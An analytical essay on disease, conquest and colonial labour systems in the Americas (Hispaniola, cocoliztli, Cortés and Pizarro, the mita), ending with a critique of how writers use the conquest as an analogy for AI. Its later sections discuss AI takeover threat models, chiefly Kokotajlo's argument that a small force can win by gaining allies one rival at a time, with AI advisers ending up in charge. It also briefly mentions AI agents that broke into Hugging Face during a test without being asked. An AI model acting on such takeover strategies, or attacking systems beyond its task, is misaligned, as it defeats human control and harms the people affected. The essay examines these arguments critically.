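Jones points out that a population shrinking by 2.3% a year loses 90% of its people in a century, though a witness wouldn't notice a catastrophe in any single year. Witnesses did describe catastrophes, so most places didn't decline this way, but the calculation shows how much a modest, lasting excess of deaths over births can reduce a population.

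### Hispaniola before smallpox

Hispaniola's population collapsed before anyone recorded smallpox there, but how far it fell is uncertain. According to Koch and colleagues, modern estimates of the island's population in 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million, though most scholars started from the same report by Bartolomé de las Casas, a Spanish colonist who became a friar and a critic of colonial rule. He put the population at 4 million. The Spanish counted 60,000 people in 1508. If both figures are right, the island lost 98.5% of its population in sixteen years.

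The Italian demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci thought this impossible. He estimated from the island's food supply, settlements and gold output that it had held perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 people. Even by his estimate, 70 to 80% of them were gone by 1508, ten years before smallpox arrived. Another count in 1514 found about 26,000 people.

Livi-Bacci blamed the gold rush. Colonists took men from their fields to the mines for months at a time, so families planted less food and had fewer children. The historian Andrés Reséndez similarly argued in *The Other Slavery* (2016) that enslavement, overwork and famine did more than disease to destroy the people of the Caribbean in these early decades.

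Other infections may have contributed to the decline. Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak on the island to 1497, and Columbus's own settlers fell ill soon after they landed in 1493, possibly with influenza. Nobody knows how many native people died of fevers that the Spanish did not describe. But exhausted, hungry people were more likely than well-fed ones to die of an illness, and the island had already lost most of its native population when smallpox struck in 1518.

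### Why some peoples lost more than others

Similar peoples suffered very different losses, which suggests that the diseases alone did not determine the outcome. Jones reports that the population of Peru's coast fell by 98%, while that of the highlands fell by about 71%. The Huamanga region of Peru lost only 20% between 1532 and 1570, which one historian attributed to a high birth rate, remote mountain villages, shrewd politics and good luck. In what is now the south-western United States, the Navajo grew steadily in number after Europeans came, and did better than their neighbours the Hopi because herding adapted more easily to pressure from settlers.

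Jones thinks such differences most likely reflect social conditions. He is probably too confident about the coast and the highlands, because altitude also affects which diseases can spread. Malaria, for example, spreads far more easily in warm lowlands. The Navajo and the Hopi are a cleaner comparison.

Archaeological evidence from the Jemez province of New Mexico also helps separate the effects of contact from those of colonisation. A Spanish expedition reached the province in 1541, but almost eighty years of occasional contact did not empty its towns. A study by the archaeologist Matthew Liebmann and others, cited by Koch and colleagues, found that the population fell by 87%, mainly in the decades after 1620, when missionaries moved in.

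*Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, applies this approach to North America as a whole. Its contributors argue that violence, slaving and the loss of land and food reduced populations directly and also made epidemics worse. Kelton's earlier work on the American Southeast shows how slaving worsened epidemics. English traders in Carolina paid native allies to capture people from other nations. The raids drove villagers into crowded, fortified towns, and the trade in captives connected those towns to the coast. In 1696 smallpox spread along this network to peoples across the region.

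Jeffrey Ostler argues in *Surviving Genocide* (2019) that the United States government later created similar conditions. In the summer of 1838 the army held Cherokee families in crowded camps before sending them west, and dysentery, measles and whooping cough killed many of them. Europeans had traded with the Cherokee for well over a century by then, so these were not virgin-soil epidemics.

Europeans also died in large numbers under bad conditions. Jones notes that 80% of the colonists at Jamestown died between 1607 and 1625, many from hunger and diseases of malnutrition, although they had grown up with Old World infections. Measles killed 40% of the soldiers who caught it during the siege of Paris in 1870–71.

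The social explanation has a limit, because epidemics sometimes devastated peoples before anyone had conquered them. In 1614 the English captain John Smith described the coast of New England as well populated. Five years later another captain found villages there abandoned after an epidemic that fishermen or traders had probably brought. Some of the villagers may have moved away, but so many died that the English who founded Plymouth in 1620 settled on the site of an empty town. Jones accepts that high mortality was a likely result of contact and denies only that it was inevitable. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan after Cortés's first retreat and killed a great many people, including the new emperor, which weakens Jones's suggestion that the city might have coped better if the disease had struck then instead of during the siege.

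### The Mexican epidemic of 1545

The deadliest epidemic may have been cocoliztli (Nahuatl for "pestilence") rather than smallpox. It broke out in Mexico in 1545 and caused high fever and bleeding. AFP's *500 years later, scientists finger germ behind Mexican 'pestilence'* (2018) puts the toll at up to 15 million. If that was 80% of the population, Mexico had nearly 19 million people in 1545. If smallpox had killed 30% in 1520, the population before it must have been at least 27 million. Many estimates are nearer 20 million, so the toll of 15 million is probably too high.

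Scholars argued about the cause of the epidemic for more than a century from written descriptions alone. Vågene and colleagues (2018), in *Salmonella enterica genomes from victims of a major sixteenth-century epidemic in Mexico*, looked for it in remains from a cemetery at Teposcolula-Yucundaa, in the southern state of Oaxaca, which historical and archaeological evidence links to the epidemic. They used a program that compares fragments of ancient DNA with the DNA of known microbes, and recovered genomes of the bacterium *Salmonella* Paratyphi C from ten people. This bacterium causes enteric fever, an illness similar to typhoid.

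"Salmonella enterica genomes from victims of a major sixteenth-century epidemic in Mexico" calls the bacterium a "strong candidate" for the cause. Kirsten Bos, a member of the research team, told AFP that they could not be certain it caused the epidemic. Their method could detect bacteria and DNA viruses, but not RNA viruses such as measles and influenza. The samples also came from a single cemetery, so they can't show what killed people hundreds of miles away. Some researchers have suggested that the cause was a native virus spread by rodents during a drought, which would mean that the deadliest epidemic of the century was not imported.

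Later finds make a European origin for the *Salmonella* more likely. *A 3,000-year-old, basal S. enterica lineage from Bronze Age Xinjiang* mentions Paratyphi C from a thirteenth-century Norwegian skeleton, so the bacterium was in Europe long before 1492. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona (Spain)* describes a Spanish soldier who carried the same lineage found in Mexico.

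Enteric fever spreads through food and water that contain traces of human waste. If *Salmonella* was the cause, the toll would have depended heavily on clean water, food and how closely people lived. In the middle of the century, Spanish officials and friars were moving scattered villagers into compact towns, where one contaminated well could infect everyone. The disease also killed Africans and, to a lesser extent, Europeans in Mexico, so native people were not the only ones vulnerable to it.

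### The Balmis expedition

Nobody in the sixteenth century knew what caused smallpox, but Europeans knew that it passed from person to person. Italian ports had been isolating ships since the fourteenth century to keep out plague, and colonial ports sometimes did the same with slave ships. A remedy that could protect a whole population came only in 1798, when the English doctor Edward Jenner published his finding that cowpox, a mild infection, protects people against smallpox.

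Five years later Charles IV of Spain paid for an expedition to take the vaccine to his colonies. Dried samples often failed on long voyages, so the physician Francisco Javier de Balmis kept the vaccine alive in 22 young boys, most of them orphans, who sailed with him from A Coruña in November 1803. He vaccinated two of them, and about nine days later took fluid from the blisters on their arms to vaccinate the next two. He repeated this across the Atlantic and landed with fresh vaccine.

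In Puerto Rico, Balmis found that local doctors had already obtained vaccine from a nearby Danish island. The party split up in Venezuela. Balmis went on to Cuba and Mexico, and then to the Philippines with another group of boys. His deputy, José Salvany, spent years crossing the Andes and died there in 1810. They set up local boards to continue the work, and together probably vaccinated several hundred thousand people.

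The expedition came 285 years after smallpox reached Hispaniola, too late for nearly everyone it might have saved. But five years after Jenner's publication was fast for a project of that size. For most of the three centuries, the main obstacle to preventing smallpox was ignorance. Once doctors had a vaccine, the obstacles were money and organisation, which took much longer than five years to overcome. Brazil recorded the last case of smallpox in the Americas in 1971.

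### What carries over to technology

Severe epidemics come close to passing the comparison test for structural consequences. They followed contact under Spanish, English and Russian rule, and sometimes where there was no foreign rule. Any regular traffic across the Atlantic would eventually have brought smallpox. The loss of nine-tenths of the population was more contingent, because it depended on repeated epidemics and on conditions that kept people from recovering between them.

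Like smallpox, some technologies have unintentionally harmed people who had no part in the exchange, and the harm depended on how those people lived. From the 1920s, for example, oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. The lead poisoned people who had never owned a car, and it harmed badly nourished children most, because their bodies absorb more of it.

The comparison fails because engineers chose lead over other additives, whereas nobody made the smallpox virus or could have changed it in 1518. The engineers also had warning, since workers at the plants that made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924. Governments could ban the additive, and eventually all of them did, but no government could have removed smallpox from Mexico by decree. Anyone who applies the disease comparison to AI or any other technology has to account for the fact that people build the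 technology and can alter it.

A pathogen makes copies of itself, while most technologies spread only if people keep making and buying them. Computer worms are an exception. In 1988 a student released one that spread through several thousand machines, much faster than he intended. But he had written the program, and within days other programmers worked out how to stop it.

Competition doesn't explain the spread of disease either. Dafoe's mechanism requires that people gain something by adopting the technology, and no society gained by catching smallpox. The colonists gained by taking over land that the epidemics had emptied, but very few of them spread disease on purpose. The clearest case of deliberate infection is from 1763, when British officers at Fort Pitt, in Pennsylvania, gave two native envoys blankets from a smallpox hospital.

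Ignorance of infection only partly excuses the Spaniards for the deaths on Hispaniola. They could not have stopped smallpox, but even without a theory of germs they could see that hungry people were dying in the mines. The Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told them so in a sermon in December 1511, seven years before the virus arrived. The colonists demanded that he retract it, but he repeated it the next Sunday.

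## Conquest and colonial rule in the Americas

The conquests show people's decisions more clearly than any other part of the American episode. Hernán Cortés chose to invade Mexico in violation of Spanish law. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had authorised him only to explore and trade, and tried to remove him from command before he sailed.

### Mexico

Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. In September he fought the Tlaxcalans, whose small independent state was surrounded by the Aztec empire, which blockaded its supply of salt and cotton. After about two weeks the Spaniards were hungry and many were wounded, but Tlaxcala's rulers decided they would be more useful as allies.

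In Tenochtitlan, Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to govern through him. Velázquez then sent a larger force to arrest Cortés, who marched to the coast, defeated the force in a night attack and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died in the fighting, though historians dispute who killed him, and hundreds of Spaniards died as they fled. Aztec envoys urged the Tlaxcalans to kill the survivors, but after debating it the Tlaxcalans kept their alliance with the Spaniards.

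In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521. The Spaniards made up about 1% of the army. The city stood in a lake, and Cortés needed boats to cut off its food. Thousands of Tlaxcalan porters carried thirteen boats over the mountains in pieces.

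### Peru

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. The Inca ruler, Atahualpa, had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar. He came to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca with several thousand lightly armed attendants, leaving his army outside. The Spaniards ambushed them and seized Atahualpa. His generals did not attack because they feared the Spaniards would kill him, and for eight months he gave orders on Pizarro's behalf.

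After Pizarro killed Atahualpa, Huáscar's supporters in Cuzco welcomed the Spaniards as enemies of their enemy. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered, such as the Huanca and the Cañari, supplied food and soldiers. The Spaniards set up Manco Inca, a brother of Atahualpa and Huáscar, as a puppet emperor. He turned on them in 1536 and besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards in Cuzco with tens of thousands of men. Kokotajlo notes that Manco's forces wiped out four columns of reinforcements. They attacked in narrow gorges, where they could roll rocks onto the road, but Spanish horsemen beat them easily on the flat ground outside Lima.

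### Weapons, allies and experience

The historian Matthew Restall argued in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that weapons explain much less than people think. SuperSummary, a study guide, quotes him as calling the attempt to explain everything by weaponry "a modern manifestation of the old superiority myth", with better machines in place of a better civilisation. He attributes the conquest to five factors working together. The three most important, which the news site ICT also reports, are disease, native political rivalries and Spanish steel. The other two are the sides' different customs of war and the wider expansion of Europe. Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives, because native allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards.

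Restall thinks the weapon that mattered most was the long steel sword, not the gun or the horse. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* agrees about the sword but finds him less convincing when he disputes that Spanish weapons in general were superior. The fighting outside Lima suggests that he underrates horses. Guns were slow to reload, and metal armour was less of an advantage than it sounds. In the short talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that many Spaniards exchanged it for Aztec cotton armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

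The argument over whether weapons or allies explain the Spanish victory is partly misconceived, because the weapons helped attract the allies. Tlaxcala's rulers wanted an alliance after seeing how the Spaniards fought, and 500 strangers without steel and horses would have had little to offer them. The Spaniards would have starved or died in battle without allies. If both were necessary, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the victory each contributed.

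Experience also helped the Spaniards. They had conquered the Canary Islands in the fifteenth century, and on Hispaniola in the 1490s they captured a chief by trickery. Pizarro had spent decades in the Americas and knew what Cortés had done in Mexico, while Atahualpa had no comparable knowledge of Spaniards. Restall likewise treats seizing rulers and seeking native allies as standard Spanish practice rather than the genius of a few men.

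### Failed conquests and long resistance

Other Spaniards had the same weapons and failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. The last independent Maya kingdom held out in the forests of Guatemala until 1697.

In southern Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553. One of their leaders, Lautaro, had worked in Valdivia's stables and knew how the Spaniards used horses. The Mapuche soon rode horses themselves, and after a victory in 1598 they drove the Spaniards out of all seven towns south of the Biobío river. Spain accepted the river as a frontier in 1641. The Chilean republic conquered the region only in the 1880s, with railways, telegraphs and repeating rifles.

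In northern Mexico, nomadic peoples whom the Spaniards lumped together as Chichimeca began attacking the road to the silver mines of Zacatecas in 1550. For forty years, forts and armed escorts failed to stop them. Around 1590 the viceroys tried the cheaper policy of withdrawing many of the soldiers, giving the Chichimeca food, clothing and cattle, and settling several hundred Tlaxcalan families among them as an example of village life.

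The Aztec and Inca states had capitals, tribute systems and a ruler whom an invader could capture. The Mapuche and the Chichimeca had none of these, so beating one group in battle did not make the others obey. Technology partly explains why the Mapuche held out after adopting horses and lost when Chile had better guns. It doesn't explain how they resisted in the first years, before they had horses, or why bribes worked on the Chichimeca after forts had failed.

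### Kokotajlo's precedents for takeover

Kokotajlo's essay disputes the assumption that anyone who takes over the world must first be stronger than everyone else combined. People had used this assumption to argue that an AI system would need something like godlike technology to take over. His counterexamples were three conquerors from the Iberian peninsula. The third, Afonso de Albuquerque, led a Portuguese campaign from 1506 to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

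Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has few resources, knows little about the place and quarrels within itself. Its technology and cunning need to be only somewhat better than its enemies'. He argues that technology alone wasn't enough, because he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. In his talk he describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey him by beating one rival at a time, gaining allies for the next fight with each victory. He therefore imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up in charge.

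He admits in his essay that he is not a historian. He worked from Wikipedia, but later read several histories and said they had not changed his view.

Readers on the forums where he posted the essay objected most often that he had neglected disease. He replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that the Spaniards were so heavily outnumbered that it hardly mattered in the Americas either. If 500 men face five million people, they are outnumbered 10,000 to one, and after an epidemic kills half of their opponents they are still outnumbered 5,000 to one. One critic answered that a society's power doesn't fall in proportion to its population, because an epidemic also kills commanders and breaks up the chain of command.

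The evidence on this point differs between the two empires. Cortés had captured Moctezuma and won over Tlaxcala before smallpox reached the Aztec capital, which supports Kokotajlo. The critic has a better case in Peru, where an epidemic probably caused the war of succession that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo observes that civil wars are common anyway, so a small force could wait for one. That is true, but his conclusion then depends on conditions the force doesn't control.

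Afonso is a weaker example than the essay suggests. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso completed his plan by 1513, but that year he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, so Muslim merchants could still carry spices to Egypt. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argued in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that the Portuguese in Asia survived largely by deferring to rulers on land who cared little about the sea. Seizing ports from such rulers is much easier than taking over their states.

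Kokotajlo also says he predicted a third case from the first two and then found Afonso. This would have been a good test if he had looked for all the expeditions of the period, but he searched for another success. When someone asked about failures after his talk, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. He added that there were no other empires like those of the Aztecs and Incas to attack. The lack of other such empires answers the charge that he chose two lucky cases out of many, but it leaves him with very few.

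The fall of Tenochtitlan and Spanish control of Mexico were also separate events. In 1521 the Tlaxcalans could reasonably believe that they had used Cortés to destroy their enemy. They kept their own government and a favoured status under Spanish rule, and elsewhere the Spaniards governed through local nobles for decades. More ships, settlers and epidemics then shifted power towards Spain. A small band without an empire behind it might have won the siege but failed to keep control of the country. Kokotajlo's modest claim still holds despite these objections, because one example is enough to show that such a takeover can happen, but we can't infer from the conquests how likely one is.

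### The encomienda and the New Laws

Cortés and Pizarro paid their followers largely in grants called encomiendas. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) explains that the holder of such a grant, an encomendero, did not own the land. In 1512, after Montesinos's sermon, the crown issued the Laws of Burgos, which required encomenderos to feed their workers and give them rest. Little changed, because the officials who were supposed to enforce the laws often held encomiendas themselves.

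Bartolomé de las Casas had held an encomienda in Cuba and, according to Winter's *Conquest*, had accompanied Velázquez's invasion of the island. He wrote his *Short Account of the Destruction of the Indies* in 1542, while lobbying Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, for reform. Charles had his own reason to listen, because if encomiendas passed from father to son, the conquerors would become a hereditary nobility an ocean away from his army.

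The New Laws of November 1542 banned native slavery and the granting of new encomiendas. Officials and clergy had to give theirs up immediately, and everyone else's would return to the crown when the holder died. In Peru, anyone who had taken part in the recent civil wars between the conquerors would also lose his encomienda, which threatened nearly every important Spaniard there.

In Mexico the royal inspector met so much opposition, including from friars, that he suspended the most unpopular clauses and let the colonists appeal. Peru's first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, insisted on enforcing the laws. Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's brother, led a rebellion against him, and the rebels killed the viceroy in battle in January 1546. Charles had already withdrawn the ban on inheritance in October 1545. His next envoy, Pedro de la Gasca, brought no army, but he could offer this concession and pardons.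 Most of the rebels deserted to him, and he had Gonzalo beheaded in 1548.

The crown retreated only partially. It kept the ban on enslavement, though colonists evaded it, especially on the frontiers. In 1549 it forbade encomenderos to take labour in place of tribute, and it limited the inheritance of encomiendas to a set number of generations. These slower measures worked better because no encomendero lost everything at once and few had reason to risk a rebellion.

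Hughes's account of momentum in electricity systems applies here too, but interests in Peru became entrenched much faster. The encomienda there was about ten years old when its holders went to war to keep it. Reform went furthest where it strengthened the crown against the colonists. Concern for native people had much less effect when the crown itself wanted their labour.

### The Valladolid debate

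In April 1550 Charles ordered a halt to new conquests until a panel of theologians and lawyers had advised him on whether they were just. Las Casas and the humanist scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued their cases separately before the panel in Valladolid that year and the next.

Sepúlveda argued that war was justified because, as Aristotle held, some people are slaves by nature, and because it would punish idolatry, save the victims of human sacrifice and prepare the way for preaching. Las Casas answered that people with cities, laws and crafts were plainly rational, and that Christians had no authority to punish the sins of people who had never accepted their rule. He conceded a duty to rescue the innocent but argued that war would kill far more people than the sacrifices did.

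The judges never issued a collective verdict. Conquests resumed, although the crown refused to let Sepúlveda print his book in Spain. In 1573 Philip II told his officials to speak of "pacification" instead of "conquest" and to use force only as a last resort. Las Casas himself had earlier proposed importing African slaves to spare native workers, and he regretted it only later in life.

### The mita

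Also in 1573, Peru's viceroy Francisco de Toledo set up the mining mita. More than 200 communities had to send one-seventh of their adult men at a time to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Dell reports quotas of 14,181 men for Potosí and 3,280 for Huancavelica. The Incas had used a labour draft with the same name, but it covered a much larger area and was mainly for farm work.

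*Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?* (Carpio and Guerrero, 2021) describes the conscripts' two-month journey from the province of Chucuito, in a group of 7,000 people, including wives and children, with 40,000 llamas. The conscripts earned between a third and a half of an ordinary labourer's wage. Many died, and many others never went home, because a man who left his village for good escaped the next draft. The mita lasted until 1812.

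### Effects of the mita today

Dell measured the mita's lasting effects by comparing communities inside its boundary, which sent conscripts, with communities outside it, which did not. Most of the boundary follows steep slopes, where the climate and population also differ between the two sides, so she used only a stretch across the southern Peruvian Andes where altitude and ethnicity are about the same on both sides. Tax assessments from 1572 show no significant difference in prosperity across this stretch before the mita began.

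Her method is called regression discontinuity. In simplified form, the model is

c = α + γM + βX + f(location) + ε

where c is the logarithm of a household's consumption in 2001, and M is 1 if its district was subject to the mita and 0 if it was not. X stands for such things as altitude and family size, f(location) allows for gradual changes across the map, and ε is whatever the model can't explain. The effect of the mita is γ, the sudden jump at the boundary. Dell estimated it with three versions of f, and also estimated the effect on stunting, meaning abnormally low height for age, among schoolchildren aged six to nine. These are her results for districts within 50 km of the boundary, with standard errors in brackets:

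| Control for location | Log consumption | Stunting, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | −0.33 (0.22) | +8.7 (4.8) |
| Distance to Potosí | −0.33 (0.10) | +7.8 (2.4) |
| Distance to the boundary | −0.22 (0.09) | +6.4 (2.3) |

A difference of −0.33 means consumption is about 28% lower, and −0.22 means about 20% lower. Dell summarizes the effects as 25% lower consumption and a stunting rate 6 percentage points higher, in a region where 40% of children are stunted. The consumption estimate in the top row is too imprecise to rule out chance, because the survey covered few districts.

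She traces the persistence to land ownership. The state kept large landowners out of the mita districts because they competed with it for workers. Elsewhere, landowners protected their workers from the draft and later lobbied for roads, which small farmers still use. After the mita ended, the government abolished communal landholding in the former mita districts without giving peasants secure titles, and outsiders seized much of the land. Big estates were therefore better for later generations than the mita, though not necessarily than secure small farms would have been.

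Migration complicates this explanation. Spanish priests gave Peruvians surnames at baptism, and a surname disappears from a district when the last family with it dies out or leaves. Carpio and Guerrero counted surnames along the same stretch of boundary and found that mita districts now have about 37% fewer than their neighbours. This is good evidence that the male population once collapsed, but it doesn't show how many men died and how many fled. If the healthiest or most skilled men fled, part of the poverty Dell measured may come from their departure rather than from what happened to those who stayed.

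Studies of this kind can also overstate their statistical significance. Neighbouring places resemble one another, so a hundred districts may contain much less information than a hundred independent observations. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, re-examined 30 studies of historical persistence with methods that allow for this, and only two results remained significant at the usual 5% level. They name Dell's study as a notable example of the field but stress that they are not trying to disprove any single paper. An insignificant result also doesn't mean that history had no effect. Dell's comparison of near neighbours guards against some false patterns better than a comparison of whole countries.

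### Settler mortality and institutions

The best-known comparison of whole countries is *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. They argued that Europeans settled where they could survive, as in New England, and set up institutions that protected property. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, Europeans sent a few officials to extract what they could. The economists argued that these institutions outlasted colonial rule and still affect incomes.

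Rich countries may be able to afford better institutions, so a correlation between income and institutions does little to prove that institutions raise income. The three economists therefore used the death rates of early European settlers, soldiers and clergy as an instrument, a variable that affects income only through institutions. Across 64 former colonies, those with higher death rates tended to have weaker protection of property in the late twentieth century, and countries with weaker protection tended to have lower incomes. The economists estimated that giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise its income as much as sevenfold.

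In 2012, the economist David Albouy challenged the data, finding that the death rates for 36 of the 64 countries were borrowed from other countries, sometimes on mistaken evidence. The data also combined death rates for soldiers on campaign, which are higher, with rates for soldiers in barracks, labourers and, in Latin America, bishops. When he corrected for these problems, the link between mortality and institutions became too weak to support reliable estimates. Acemoglu and his colleagues replied that their result holds if they cap the most extreme death rates. Others have objected that settlers also brought their education, which may have raised incomes directly.

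If the theory is right, the colonisers had limited choice over the institutions they designed, because mosquito-borne disease helped determine where they designed good ones. The mita is better evidence for the role of choice because the disease environment was similar on both sides of its boundary.

### Silver with and without a draft

Spaniards took much the same steel, horses and ships to every part of the Americas. Their circumstances differed in whether they found allies and a ruler to capture, how much labour they could compel, and what the crown allowed. The effects of compelled labour and crown policy are clearest in the silver mines, because the mines used such similar technology.

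Silver mining did not require a labour draft like Toledo's. Potosí's early miners had worked without the mita, and Dell notes that Toledo wanted to restore the output that free labour had achieved in the 1550s, before epidemics reduced the number of workers and raised their wages. Zacatecas refined silver with mercury, as Potosí did from the 1570s, but its mine owners relied mostly on hired workers. The Chichimeca who lived nearby had no settled villages from which officials could draft men. By the end of the century, about two-thirds of the workers in Mexico's silver mines worked for wages, and the mines made their owners rich. In Peru, the state could impose a draft, and conscripts were cheaper than hired workers.

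## The Americas analogy in arguments about AI

Writers on AI have used the conquest of the Americas to argue that the public underrates AI, that AI may overthrow humanity, and that AI companies are plundering poorer countries. They reach different conclusions largely because they cast AI in different roles, such as the land that the explorers found or the explorers themselves.

### AI as newly found land

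Douthat (2026), in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, compares people today with Europeans in the early 1500s, who knew that Columbus had found something but not what it was. He matches three things it might have been with three views of AI. A few more islands like the Canaries stand for the view that AI will matter about as much as the internet, whole continents for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and a land containing the Fountain of Youth for the belief that people will merge with their machines or be killed by them.

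Europeans at home relied on reports from explorers, who had reason to exaggerate because they needed money for the next voyage. Douthat, a newspaper columnist with no technical background, feels he is in the position of those Europeans when he talks to people in the AI industry. He notes that the people who expected continents turned out to be right, but that this is no reason to think their counterparts are right about AI. In the column, first published as *Pay More Attention to A.I.*, he concludes only that readers should follow the subject more closely.

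Europeans in 1500 had some evidence of how large the new lands were. In August 1498, Columbus found fresh water far out at sea off Venezuela and reasoned that only a very large land could feed such a river. He was right about the land, and the river was the Orinoco, but he also suspected that it flowed from the Garden of Eden. A careful reader in Seville would have believed the report of fresh water and ignored the theory about Eden. Readers of AI companies' announcements can similarly separate test results from the forecasts that come with them.

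The comparison's main weakness is that AI's effects depend partly on what people build, buy and permit, while the size of South America didn't depend on what Europeans believed or how much they invested. Exaggerated predictions about AI can even help bring about what they predict, because investors who believe them pay for more computers.

### AI as the conqueror

Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2024) write in *Genesis* that AI is arriving on humanity's shores and, like the conquistadors, causing both excitement and mistrust. Kissinger was a former US secretary of state, and his co-authors had held senior posts at Microsoft and Google. According to the blog Bayesian Investor (2024), the book also compares people's readiness for AI with the Aztecs' readiness for the Spaniards. The Washington Times (2024) summarises the book as a call to prepare for a time when humans are no longer in charge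 of the Earth.

Lobo extends their image in *The Silicon Conquistadors*, warning against people who might side with AI as Malinche, Cortés's interpreter, sided with the Spaniards. But Malinche was a slave when a Maya community gave her to Cortés in 1519, and neither she nor the Tlaxcalans owed the Aztecs anything. The peoples of Mexico had never formed a single side that anyone could betray, and humanity may not form one if some people expect to gain from AI. Kokotajlo's precedents for takeover allow for this, since he imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them.

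Lobo also proposes a new Valladolid debate about AI, because he thinks people today can still pause what is coming, as the invaded peoples could not. This proposal doesn't fit his comparison of humanity to the invaded peoples. Charles V could halt the conquests because the conquistadors were his subjects, while Moctezuma had no power to call such a debate. If people can pause AI, it is because they are also building it, which puts them in the position of the Spanish as well as the invaded. The original debate is also a discouraging precedent, since it did not stop the conquests for long.

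Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. In a podcast excerpted in the forum thread *Foyle's Shortform*, he imagines Aztecs watching a ship approach that is larger than any they could build. One says their warriors can handle the few men on board. Another replies that people with better ships may also have better weapons, perhaps sticks that make a noise and cause a man to fall over. The first asks where he got that idea, since nobody knows how to make such a stick.

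The Aztec analogy is a good answer to anyone who feels safe because they can't imagine how an AI would win, but it doesn't establish that the Spanish ship carried a decisive weapon. In the real war, Aztec warriors learned to dodge gunfire by zigzagging, and the Spaniards still needed tens of thousands of allies. Other examples make the same point. Yudkowsky also uses an army from 1825 facing a tank that comes through a portal from 2025. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the interviewer Konstantin Kisin, in a transcript on The Singju Post, that he often uses squirrels, which have no idea of guns or traps.

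A larger difficulty is that the conquistadors already wanted gold, land, titles and converts before they sailed. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an artificial superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Their critics dispute whether such a system would have aims that conflict with people's. The conquest of Mexico can't settle this, because the conquistadors had their aims from the start. In the formula for the strength of an analogy, the dispute is about r, the probability that the mechanism also operates in the target case.

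Yudkowsky argues separately about the aims of AI. He cites chatbots that have drawn users into delusions and then argued against friends who tried to help. He doesn't claim to know that these chatbots want anything, but thinks they behave as if they had a preference, much as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. He adds that people destroy orangutans' forests for palm oil without wishing the animals harm. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, complain that his book with Soares lacks evidence. They have a commercial interest in this dispute too, and say that their critics accuse them of working to destroy the world.

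Some sceptics go further and say that a program does nothing until someone instructs it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against this, because nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack the company. But it happened during a test that people had set up, and the break-in is weak evidence that an AI system would want to rule anyone.

Even real conflicts of aims often end without conquest. The forum essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful agents with clashing goals usually settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. The Americas provide examples of the first two. The Haudenosaunee and the Dutch traded furs for guns, and Spain accepted a frontier with the Mapuche in 1641. However, the essay's claim is about cases where every agent is powerful, and the Mapuche kept their land only as long as they could defend it. A peaceful settlement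 with AI would be similarly insecure if AI systems kept gaining strength and people did not.

### AI companies as empires

In another version of the analogy, the AI companies are the conquerors. In *The Age of Discovery, seen from Seville*, the privacy lawyer Peter Fleischer (2025) lists what Europeans brought to the Americas: better ships and weapons, capital to fund the voyages, and a belief in their own cultural and religious superiority. He thinks the list also describes the people leading the AI race.

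The sociologists Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias have a more developed theory, which they call data colonialism. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they say that they use "colonialism" literally. They define it by its long-run function, which was to take resources, make the taking seem normal, and so help capitalism grow. They told D'Alton that the old colonialism seized land, resources and labour. The new one, they argue, seizes data about people's lives. They stress that data, unlike oil, don't lie in the ground, so companies must first reorganise daily life to produce them. An app-based taxi company, for example, records every journey, wait and rating.

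Couldry and Mejias conclude that deleting an app achieves little, and that governments should regulate the collection of data. They credit the European Union's data protection law of 2018 with challenging the idea that companies may process whatever data they like. But that law relies on each person's consent, which offers little protection when companies can combine scraps of data to identify someone who never gave a name.

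Couldry and Mejias's parallel with the Requerimiento is more doubtful. This Spanish document, in use from 1513, told native people to accept the rule of the crown and the Church or face war and enslavement. The Spaniards read it out in a language their listeners didn't know. Couldry and Mejias compare it to the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. But a person who refuses those terms usually loses the use of a website, not their freedom. Taking data also differs from taking land, because a person still has their data after a company copies it, whereas a village that lost its fields went hungry. The harm from copying comes later, from what the company does with the data.

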